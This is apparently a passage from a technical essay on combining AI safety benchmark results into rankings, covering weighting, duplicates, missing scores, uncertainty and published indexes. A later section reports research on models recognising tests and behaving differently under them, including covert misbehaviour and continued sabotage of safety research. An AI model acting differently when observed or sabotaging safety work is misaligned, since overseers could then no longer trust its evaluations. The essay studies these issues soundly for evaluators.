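Changing one weight can be enough to change the ranking. Suppose the evaluator changes the weight on biological misuse and divides the rest equally among the other seven benchmarks. B's mean stays at 91.0, because B scores 91 on biological misuse and averages 91 on the others. A overtakes B once the weight falls below 9.6%, and overtakes C once it falls below 8.3%. Few people could say confidently whether biological misuse should make up 12.5% or 9% of a safety score.

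### Where weights can come from

A benchmark's weight can be based on the formula for expected harm, by multiplying the number of relevant requests by the average harm from one failure. People can dispute such weights with evidence, but evaluators lack most of the estimates needed to calculate them.

Experts can fill some of the gaps through a budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the benchmarks and the average allocations become the weights. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people become inconsistent with more. It also warns that experts may give points for urgency instead of importance. For example, an expert who has just read about a prompt injection attack might give the prompt injection benchmark extra points because companies are neglecting the problem.

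In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two benchmarks at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Eight benchmarks require 28 comparisons. Seven would be enough to calculate the weights, but the extra comparisons reveal contradictions, such as rating jailbreaks above sycophancy, sycophancy above cheating and cheating above jailbreaks.

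In both methods, people usually judge how important something is, but a weighted mean uses their answers as exchange rates. In conjoint analysis, researchers instead ask people to choose between complete scenarios, such as the rows for models A and B, and infer the exchange rates from their choices. This requires a large sample, and the results depend on who takes part and how the researchers frame the choices.

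Weights can also be based on the product's intended use. A company choosing a writing assistant might give 30% of the weight to truthful answers and 30% to harmless requests answered, then divide the remaining 40% equally among the other six benchmarks. These weights rank A first with 90.9, ahead of B with 90.5 and C with 87.7. They may suit the company, but they give biological misuse less than 7%, and the victims of an attack would not be the company's customers. A regulator would have good reason to choose different weights for the same product.

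Statistical methods calculate weights from the benchmark scores. Factor analysis can reduce double counting among benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together, but the OECD stresses that the resulting weights don't measure importance. The weights can also change when new models are added. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes a mixed method, in which experts set a minimum and maximum for each weight and a program chooses the weights within those limits that best separate the things being ranked. Setting limits is a sensible way for experts to express uncertain opinions. But separating models is a poor goal for a safety composite, because models may differ most on something that does little harm.

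The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country, or each model, the weights that make it look best relative to the others, so governments can't complain that the weights are unfair to them. On the invented table, all three models would get the top mark. A would get it with all the weight on truthful answers, and C with all the weight on jailbreaks. B would get it with the weight divided equally between biological misuse and harmless requests, where it averages 91.5, compared with 89 for C and 77 for A.

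The OECD tried five of these methods on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland came first or joint first every time, but Norway ranged from 5th to 16th. South Korea was 5th with equal weights and 2nd with the analytic hierarchy process, which put more weight on technology exports and university enrolment, where South Korea did well. The handbook concludes that weights are value judgments whichever method produces them, and that a composite can still be valid if its designers explain how they chose them. For a safety composite, that means publishing how many failures of one kind the designers treat as equivalent to one failure of another.

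### Why a weight is not the same as influence

A benchmark's influence on the ranking depends on its nominal weight in the formula, how widely its scores spread, and how they correlate with scores on the other benchmarks. A saturated benchmark has little influence even with a large weight.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who averages staff members' scores for publications, teaching and administration. It measures each score's influence by its squared correlation with the average. If the scores are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications have an influence of 0.78, and teaching and administration have 0.11 each. Correlations can create an imbalance even if the dean gives all three scores the same variance. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other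 and not at all with publications, they each have an influence of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications.

Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in published indexes, using a version of this measure that allows for curved relationships. In a 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights of the four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%, but their influence was nearly equal because countries that did well on one usually did well on the others.

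In the invented table, scores span 38 points on biological misuse and 3 points on plain harmful requests. With equal weights, biological misuse can therefore separate two models' means by up to 4.75 points, and plain harmful requests by less than 0.4. The models rank A, B, C on truthfulness, sycophancy, cheating and over-refusal, which together have half the total weight, but they rank C, B, A on the mean.

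Designers can try to choose weights that give each part the influence they want. Paruolo and colleagues derive a formula for these weights, but it sometimes gives negative ones, in which case no ordinary set of weights can achieve the target. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, instead use a computer to search for the weights that come closest. They also separate a part's own influence from the influence it has through its correlations with other parts. A negative contribution from the correlations suggests that the parts conflict. They cite a sustainability index for which an earlier analysis had recommended a scoreboard of separate results because its parts conflicted. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks conflict in the same way.

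Equalising influence isn't always right. On the invented table, it would hide A's worst failure, as min–max rescaling does. Measuring influence is most useful for detecting when a composite doesn't work as its designers say.

### Duplicate benchmarks

Adding a copy of a benchmark gives the original result more weight without providing new evidence about a model. Any of the three invented models can come first, depending on which benchmark the evaluator copies.

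| Copies added | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.75 | C, B, A |
| Two of jailbreaks resisted | 91.4 | 91.0 | 93.2 | C, A, B |
| One of harmless requests answered | 90.4 | 91.1 | 90.4 | B, then A and C tied |
| Three of agent runs without cheating | 91.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 | A, B, C |

Voting rules have the same problem. Under pairwise majority, C ties with A and B, but with one extra copy of the jailbreak benchmark it beats each of them by 5 to 4.

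Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but near-duplicates, such as two sets of jailbreaks written by different teams, are harder to deal with. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, most of which test agents' abilities, with two sets of supporting software for each model. They then selected benchmarks one at a time to cover as many different rankings as possible. Once they had selected 12, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already selected.

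The other 42 can still be useful. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other, and a model's one serious failure could be in that half. The OECD therefore advises against identifying double counting by correlation alone. In one of its examples, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but an index designer could reasonably say they measure different things.

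An alternative is to keep similar benchmarks and make them share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out conditions for doing this fairly. Every benchmark should have some weight, near-copies should have similar weights, small changes to a benchmark should change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy should hardly affect the weights of benchmarks that are very different from it.

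Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that requiring a group's total weight to stay the same when near-copies join it conflicts with treating near-copies alike. Suppose one benchmark stands alone and three others are very similar to each other, so the single benchmark gets half the weight and the group gets the other half. If the three are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count almost as one, giving them 1/8 each and the third 1/4. A tiny change in the distances could therefore cause a large change in the weights.

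Their own method represents each benchmark as a point surrounded by a ball of fixed radius. Where balls overlap, the benchmarks share that region equally, and each benchmark's weight is its share of the total volume covered. Suppose three benchmarks lie on a line at 0, 0.2 and 10, with a radius of 1. On a line, each ball is an interval of length 2, and the intervals of the two close benchmarks overlap by 1.8. Each of those two gets 0.2 of its own plus half the overlap, for a total of 1.1, while the distant benchmark gets 2. The weights are 26%, 26% and 48%, so the similar pair has 52% of the total, compared with 67% under equal weights.

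This method satisfies their conditions only for ordinary geometric distance. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the idea to any measure of distance. Its main example is a social media campaign that posts thousands of versions of one message, but the extended method also applies to benchmarks. The method links any two benchmarks that are closer than a threshold and groups those with identical links into classes. It gives every class the same weight and divides that weight equally among the benchmarks in the class. It repeats these steps over a range of thresholds and averages the results. The limit on the total weight that a group of near-copies can gain doesn't depend on how many there are.

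If the eight original benchmarks are far enough apart, this rule gives the jailbreak benchmark and its two copies a weight of 4.2% each, and the models' means return to 90.0, 91.0 and 91.75. But somebody has to choose the measure of distance, and that choice can change the ranking, just as choosing the weights can.

### Balance of Benchmarks

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested weight sharing on developers' published results. Their dataset has 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, so only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark have a score.

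The first puts the scores on a common scale. For each benchmark, a program fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from a model's overall ability, much as item response theory does for single test questions. This lets easy benchmarks tell weak models apart and hard ones tell strong models apart.

The second part sets the weights. A language model converts each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists gives the distance d between the benchmarks. The program then calculates how crowded each benchmark's neighbourhood is:

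ρ = the sum of e^(−d² / 2h²) over all benchmarks, including itself.

The constant h determines how similar two descriptions must be to count as neighbours. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1/ρ. An isolated benchmark has a ρ of 1. If four exact copies are added, each of the five has a ρ of 5 and a weight of 1/5, so together they count as one benchmark. Finally, the program finds the abilities that best fit the weighted scores by alternating between fitting the curves and fitting the abilities for six rounds.

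To test the method, Lin and Lin added four copies of one benchmark and measured how many places the models moved on average. They did this for eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average places moved |
|---|---|
| Mean of standardised scores | 5.91 |
| Fitted curves, equal weights | 1.95 |
| Fitted curves, shared weights | 0.63 |
| Fitted curves, shared weights, reworded descriptions | 0.96 |

Individual models sometimes moved much further, by up to 44 places with exact copies and 55 with reworded descriptions.

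Shared weights lost their advantage over equal weights when few models had results for the copies. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, models moved an average of 0.76 places with shared weights and 0.68 with equal weights. If a model had a score only on the original, the group counted for just a fifth of its intended weight. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating ρ separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it had results. The average movement then fell to 0.15 places.

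Sharing weights made rankings more stable but didn't clearly improve their accuracy. Rankings based on shared and equal weights predicted results about equally well on benchmarks that the researchers had held back. Using more benchmarks helped more. In one comparison, replacing a selected set of ten with the full collection raised the average correlation with held-back rankings from 0.80 to 0.84. After the researchers removed benchmarks that developers had run inconsistently, the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

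Similar benchmarks can be worth keeping. In a simulation that fixed the total weight on each ability, adding copies of a benchmark left the error unchanged, but adding new measurements of the same ability reduced it. Two independent jailbreak benchmarks can therefore measure resistance to jailbreaks more precisely than one, without giving that resistance more weight.

The curves are a problem for safety benchmarks because they assume that a more able model should score higher on every benchmark, which can't be true of both refusal and over-refusal if the two conflict. An evaluator could use the weights without the curves. Even then, similar descriptions don't prove that two benchmarks measure the same behaviour, and Lin and Lin did not check this for the benchmarks whose weights they reduced most.

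### Missing results

Suppose the developer of A has not published A's score on biological misuse. The usual ways of filling in a missing score all give A a much better result than the 60 it would have scored.

| Treatment of A's missing score | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score (60) | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.75 | C |
| Drop the benchmark for every model | 94.3 | 91.0 | 90.9 | A |
| Average A's other seven scores | 94.3 | 91.0 | 91.75 | A |
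| Fill in the average of B and C (94.5) | 94.3 | 91.0 | 91.75 | A |
| Fill in the lowest published score (91) | 93.9 | 91.0 | 91.75 | A |
| Fill in zero | 82.5 | 91.0 | 91.75 | C |

Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate. More advanced versions predict the value from the model's other scores, but model A refused 98% of plain harmful requests and resisted 97% of jailbreaks, so a prediction based on those scores would probably be far too high. Imputation assumes that missing results follow the same pattern as known ones, but safety evaluators are often looking for results that break the pattern.

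Why a result is missing therefore matters. The OECD distinguishes between results that are missing by chance, results whose absence depends on something else in the data, and results whose absence depends on the missing value itself. A crashed test might be an example of chance. A developer that tests only its largest models leaves gaps that depend on model size. When a developer withholds bad scores, the gaps depend on the scores themselves. Most imputation methods don't allow for that kind of gap, and no statistical test can detect it from the published results alone.

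Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values and repeats the analysis for each, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the values chosen. A simpler check is to try the lowest and highest possible scores. A's mean must be between 82.5 and 95.0, and A comes first only if its missing score is above 74. An evaluator can then look for evidence that the score is that high.

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) uses rankings instead of guessing a missing score. It considers every complete ranking compatible with the known results, then combines the benchmarks with a Borda count. On biological misuse, C is known to rank above B, so A could be first, second or third. Averaging the three possibilities gives A one point on that benchmark. A's true score would have earned none, so withholding it raises A's Borda total from 11 to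 12. The method suits gaps that arise by chance, but it still rewards a developer for withholding a result that would have placed its model last.

Shi and colleagues note that model releases typically cover only a small subset of popular benchmarks, so selective reporting is a realistic concern. Lin and Lin caution that the unpublished scores in their dataset may differ systematically from the published ones. When they hid results from a nearly complete set of scores, rankings became less accurate as the chance of hiding a result depended more strongly on its score. This happened with both equal and shared weights, so better weights can't correct for selective reporting.

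Treating every missing result as a failure removes the incentive to hide bad ones, but it also penalizes small developers that can't afford a test and models that came out before the benchmark existed. The best remedy is for the evaluator to run the missing test. If that is impossible, the evaluator should leave the model out of any ranking that depends on the result.

### Pooling items and Simpson's paradox

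Missing results can also reverse a ranking within a single benchmark, for example when models X and Y each have results on 1,000 items, but not the same ones.

| | Easy items passed | Hard items passed | All items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |
| Y | 810 of 900 (90%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 865 of 1,000 (86.5%) |

X is better on both easy and hard items, but Y's overall pass rate is 23 percentage points higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because 90% of X's items were hard and 90% of Y's were easy. The overall rates therefore mostly compare X's results on hard items with Y's on easy ones. If both models had the same mix of easy and hard items, X would lead by 5 points, whatever the mix. For instance, weighting the easy and hard pass rates equally gives X 77.5% and Y 72.5%.

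A safety test could produce such a gap if an agent's longer and harder runs timed out and the evaluator discarded them, or if a developer published results only for the easier categories. Comparing the models only on items that both completed prevents the reversal, but it doesn't solve selective reporting.

Even when every model answers every item, pooling the items can give a different ranking from averaging the benchmark scores, because pooling weights each benchmark by its number of items. In HELM Safety, pooling would give the smallest of the five benchmarks less than 0.2% of the weight.

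The two methods agree on the invented table because every benchmark has 200 items. If the biological misuse benchmark had 100 items and the models' percentages stayed the same, pooling would reduce its weight to 6.7%. The pooled rates would then be 92.0% for A, 91.3% for C and 91.0% for B, so A would move from last to first.

Pooling makes sense when the items come from the same source, such as two batches of one jailbreak benchmark, because the larger batch gives a more precise estimate. It can also make sense if the number of items of each kind matches how often people make such requests. But a benchmark's length usually reflects how easily its authors could write or collect items, which has little to do with how much harm a failure would cause.

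## Uncertainty and the stability of a ranking

On the ordinary mean, model C leads model B by 0.75 points, or 12 passes in 1,600 responses. A second round of testing could easily erase that lead. An evaluator needs to know how much a composite score would change by chance, and how much the ranking depends on choices that others might reasonably have made differently.

### Where the error comes from

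Error can come from having few items, randomness in the model's output, the judge, and the choice of benchmarks. Treating these sources separately helps because reducing one often doesn't reduce the others.

A benchmark's items are a sample of those its authors could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for how far a pass rate p on n items typically falls from the rate on all such items:

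SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

B's 90% on prompt injections has a standard error (SE) of 2.1 points, and halving it would take four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below a score to 1.96 above. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Suppose a jailbreak benchmark disguises each of 50 requests in four ways. If a model always responded the same way to all four versions, the 200 items would provide no more information than 50, and the true standard error would be twice the calculated one. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one.

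A model can also give different responses to the same request. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from noise from the choice of items. Averaging K responses to each item divides the variance from prediction noise by K but leaves the rest unchanged. In one of Miller's examples, two responses per item reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because this changes the behaviour under test.

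Judges add error that adding more test items can't remove. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In this test and one on political content, standard errors that ignored such differences were 53% to 70% too small.

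Suppose a composite has a standard error of 0.7 points from its items, and changing the judge typically moves it by 1 point. The combined error is √(0.7² + 1²), or about 1.2 points. Quadrupling the number of items reduces this only to 1.1, while averaging three independent judges reduces it to 0.9.

Real judges often make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have a pairwise correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) illustrates the possible loss. By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when r is about 0.44.

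If the same judge marks two models, its general strictness largely cancels out of the difference between their scores, but a bias against one model's style doesn't. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in models that process audio, people checked 500 verdicts from a language-model judge. The judge had marked 43 safe responses as unsafe and only 3 unsafe ones as safe, so it put the unsafe rate in that sample at 45.2% instead of 37.2%. It often marked harmless responses as unsafe because their topic was dangerous. A judge like this could penalise a model that discusses such topics safely more than one that refuses to discuss them.

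The choice of benchmarks can matter more than the number of items. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set, the ranges of possible ranks overlapped for many models. Changing the prompts made much less difference.

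### An interval for the composite

If the errors on different benchmarks are independent, the standard error of a weighted mean is

SE(S) = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + wₙ²SEₙ²).

With 200 independent items per benchmark and equal weights, the standard error is 0.69 points for A, 0.71 for B and 0.66 for C. The standard error of the difference between C and B is √(0.66² + 0.71²), or about 0.97. C's lead over B is 0.75 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 2.7, so the results are compatible with B being slightly better. The intervals for C's lead over A (−0.1 to 3.6) and B's lead over A (−0.9 to 2.9) also include zero. With the same scores, each benchmark would need about 1,300 items for the interval for C's lead over B to exclude zero.

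Medians, interquartile means and min–max composites have no such simple formula, but an evaluator can estimate their intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each benchmark, a program draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing some to appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates every model's scores and composite from these items, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of a model's composites is its interval. "Stratified" means that the program resamples each benchmark separately, which keeps its size and weight constant.

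Agarwal and colleagues recommend this method for reinforcement learning, where they resample training runs within each game. In their tests, the intervals were reliable with as few as ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Both the formula and the bootstrap give C's perfect score on plain harmful requests an error of zero, although 200 passes can't show that C would never fail.

These intervals describe how the results might change with new items for the same eight benchmarks. A claim about safety benchmarks in general needs a wider interval, because C's lead over B varies from 9 points on prompt injections to −12 on harmless requests. If the eight benchmarks were a random sample of possible benchmarks, the standard error of the average lead would be 2.6 points and its interval would run from −5.3 to 6.8. This is only a rough guide, since the benchmarks were not chosen at random. If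 the evaluator defines safety as performance on these eight benchmarks, the narrower interval applies.

### Comparing models item by item

The calculations above treat the models as if they had taken different tests. When the models answer the same items, an evaluator can subtract one model's result from the other's on each item and calculate the standard error of those differences. The difficulty of items that both models pass or both fail then adds no noise to the comparison.

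On truthful answers, for example, A fails 20 items and C fails 28. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, A's 4-point lead would have a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval from −2.4 to 10.4. If instead both models failed 18 of the same items, only A failed another two and only C failed another ten, the same lead would have a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval from 0.6 to 7.4.

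Miller gives a formula for evaluators who have only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' results on individual items:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂).

Wang estimates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing while also averaging several responses reduces it to between 2 and 4. The figures may differ for safety benchmarks, but pairing requires no extra testing if the evaluator keeps the results for each item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends these methods to more than two models.

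Pairing can't establish whether C or B ranks higher. Even if their failures overlapped as much as their scores allow on every benchmark, the interval for C's lead over B would still include zero, running from −0.4 to 1.9. Under the same assumption, the interval for C's lead over A would be entirely above zero, from 0.4 to 3.1.

### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard that shows C first, B second and A third implies more certainty than these results support. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), also by Neuhof and Benjamini, describes how to give each model a range of ranks on a test. The evaluator compares every pair of models and adjusts for the number of comparisons, because with more comparisons, more differences appear significant by chance. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models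 minus the number that are significantly worse.

Without pairing, no two of the three invented models differ significantly on the mean, so each has a rank range of 1 to 3. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, a paired comparison would give ranges of 1 to 2 for C, 1 to 3 for B and 2 to 3 for A.

A bootstrap can also show how often each model comes first. On the invented table, C would lead in roughly 75% of the resamples, B in 20% and A in 2%. These frequencies are useful, but rank intervals based on a bootstrap can be too narrow. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with tied models, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests.

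With enough items, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a margin the evaluator chose in advance, such as 2 percentage points. With that margin, C's lead of 0.75 points over B would be too small to matter even if it were certain.

### Why noise lowers a worst-case score

Adding benchmarks tends to lower a model's minimum score by chance alone. If a model has the same true score m on every benchmark, and each measured score has a standard error of s, its minimum score will average about m − cs, where c is 1.4 for eight benchmarks and 2.2 for 50.

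Noise lowers the minimum most for models with similar scores across benchmarks. If B's true scores were those in its row, its minimum in a new test would average about 86.7 instead of 88, because any of several benchmarks could produce the lowest score by chance. C's minimum would fall by only a fraction of a point. A's would stay at about 60 on average, since its score on any other benchmark is unlikely to be lower than its score on biological misuse. Comparing minimums is therefore fairest when every model is tested on the same benchmarks with the same number of items.

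### A stability check

Confidence intervals don't cover the evaluator's choices. An evaluator can test the effect of these choices by changing one at a time in the planned composite and recording the new order. The following check starts with the ordinary mean of the eight percentages, which ranks the models C, B, A.

| Choice | Alternative | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normalisation | Min–max rescaling or z-scores | A, C, B |
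| | Log-odds, with 0.5 added to passes and failures | C, A, B |
| 2. Summary | Median or interquartile mean | A, C, B |
| | Minimum or mean of the worst quarter | B, C, A |
| 3. Weights | Equal weight for four subjects | A, B, C |
| 4. Benchmark set | Remove jailbreaks or prompt injections | B, C, A |
| | Remove biological misuse | A, B, C |
| | Remove any one of the other five | C, B, A |
| 5. Model set | Add D | C, B, A, D |

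Adding model D can't change the order of the other models under the mean, but it can under some alternatives, including Borda. Combinations of changes can also affect the ranking. Four normalisations, five summaries, three sets of weights, nine sets of benchmarks and two sets of models make 1,080 versions, which a computer can calculate quickly. The share of versions that rank C first depends on which alternatives the evaluator included, so it isn't the probability that C is safest.

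This check supports no overall order, but it does support some narrower conclusions, because they each concern a single benchmark and don't depend on the aggregation rule. A's refusal rate on requests about biological misuse is 31 points lower than B's (interval 23 to 39). C's answer rate on harmless requests is 12 points lower than B's (interval 5 to 19). Both gaps remain significant after correcting for all 24 comparisons between two models on one benchmark. An evaluator can report these gaps with much more confidence than an overall winner.

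### How often leads fail simple tests

Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, applied a similar check to public leaderboards. Researchers often describe the model with the best average as "state of the art", which readers may take to mean that it is clearly and consistently better. Oh tested three parts of that claim for each pair of models:

- Effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks. A lead fails at 0.2 or below.
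- Win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. It fails at 60% or below.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal erases the lead. It fails at 20% or below.

Oh used up to 20 of the top models from each of ten sets of results. The table shows the percentage of pairs that failed.

| Leaderboard | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
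|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (academic knowledge) | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| VBench (video generation) | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, two categories | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TabArena, several categories | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, numerical predictions | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
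| TSFM (forecasting), absolute error | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM (forecasting), squared error | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Overall, 891 of the 1,702 pairs (52%) failed at least one test. The ten sets aren't fully independent, since three come from TabArena and two use the same forecasts with different error measures. The choice of measure matters a lot in those two sets, because squaring the errors gives large ones more influence, so a single unusual dataset can determine the average.

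Adding tasks didn't solve the problem, since the failure rates on HELM MMLU were about the same with seven subjects as with all 57. The rates were highest among the top ten models, where people care most about the order. Oh acknowledges that the thresholds are debatable, but at least 30% of pairs on HELM MMLU still failed when any one threshold was relaxed.

None of these leaderboards measures safety, and the tests need careful interpretation for those that do. All three leads in the invented table fail all three tests. B's lead over A has an effect size of 0.08 and a win rate of 1 in 8, and it disappears without the biological misuse benchmark. But A's failure on that benchmark may be a good reason to prefer B. A low breakdown point shows which benchmark decides the ranking, but the evaluator still has to judge whether that benchmark should decide it.

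### Reusing a benchmark under many weightings

Reusing a test creates another source of error. Developers see their scores, change their models and submit them again, so a model can gradually fit the items in the test without improving on new ones. This can happen even if the items stay secret, because developers learn a little about them from each score.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an earlier study of more than 100 machine learning competitions that found little serious overfitting from ordinary benchmark reuse. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, and most submissions reveal little because they don't set a record.

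That protection weakens when users can choose their own weights. Suppose three models are scored on two benchmarks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% and 10%. With equal weights, the second model is best and the third sets no record, but the third is best if all the weight is on the second benchmark. With more benchmarks, more submissions can lead under some set of weights, and each new leader reveals more about the hidden items.

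Allouah and Duchi calculated how many test items an evaluator needs to report the best score accurately after k submissions, whatever weights people choose. With a fixed number of benchmarks, the number of items needed grows in proportion to log k. It also grows exponentially with the number of benchmarks, until it reaches the order of √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. These results describe the worst case, in which developers use the feedback as effectively as possible.

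They also attacked four existing collections of language model tests. Their program created thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to send each question to one of two models. It submitted the routers, kept the rules that the feedback favoured and combined these by majority vote into a final router. In one version, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall average. In the other, it showed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

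The final router came first on the reused items in 48.5% of trials with overall averages and 95.2% with task scores, but it never came first on items that the researchers had held back. When a router had to improve on earlier submissions by more than half a percentage point under some weighting, the rate of coming first only on the reused items was still 66.8% on one collection with task scores, compared with 8.4% when only the overall average counted.

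Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such errors. The attack used up to 32,768 submissions, far more than a developer would normally make to a safety leaderboard. Still, the result shows a drawback of publishing every column and letting readers choose the weights, even though this makes a composite easier to inspect. An evaluator can reduce the problem by withholding some items and checking new leaders on them.

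### Bias that every test shares

Averaging reduces errors only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose each of k benchmarks has independent noise with a standard deviation of s, and all of them overstate a model's safety by b points. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to s/√k but leaves the bias at b, so adding benchmarks would narrow the evaluator's uncertainty interval without correcting the overstatement.

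This could happen if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates and doesn't always mention it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

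Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" on how safely a model will act in use.

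Awareness of being tested can also bias safety scores downward. A post on the Alignment Forum, *models may behave worse when eval aware*, reports that recognising an artificial setting doesn't reliably improve behaviour, because the effect depends on what the model thinks the setting is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that different ways of thinking about a test had different effects, so counting how often a model mentions being tested can be misleading.

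A bias that was the same for every model would not change the ranking, but it could still make an unsafe model look acceptable. If some models recognise tests more often than others, the bias can change the ranking too. A bias of 1 point in C's favour would account for its whole lead over B.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this difficulty when it tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in none, but AISI advised caution, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). The set consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, so running more variants would not have solved the problem.

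## How published safety indexes combine their results

Publishers of safety indexes have chosen different scales, weights and rules. HELM Safety, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index and AILuminate each give a model one number or grade. FAR.AI estimates what it would cost to defeat a model's safeguards, Gray Swan reports each benchmark separately, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models.

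### HELM Safety

Stanford researchers created HELM Safety in 2024 because developers rarely reported results on the same tests. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for public results for 24 models on five benchmarks, and found a full evaluation for only 17 of the 120 model-benchmark pairs. They ran all 120 evaluations themselves, so no developer could gain by withholding a score.

| Benchmark | Why they chose it | Items in 2024 |
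|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social discrimination | 58,492 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Requests that almost everyone considers harmful | 100 |
| HarmBench | How well jailbreaks work | 321 |
| XSTest | Edge cases and excessive refusals | 450 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Attacks written by people, some with a model's help | 38,961 |

The composite is an equally weighted mean of the five results, each on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

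Kaiyom and colleagues drew six risk categories from developers' acceptable-use policies: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They picked benchmarks that each emphasise a different category. None of the benchmarks tests how an agent behaves while carrying out a task.

Equal weights favour strict models here. Three of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, while over-refusal has less than a fifth of the total weight because it counts mainly through the harmless prompts in XSTest. A program that refused everything would score at least 0.6 if the judges gave every refusal full marks on the three harmful-request benchmarks.

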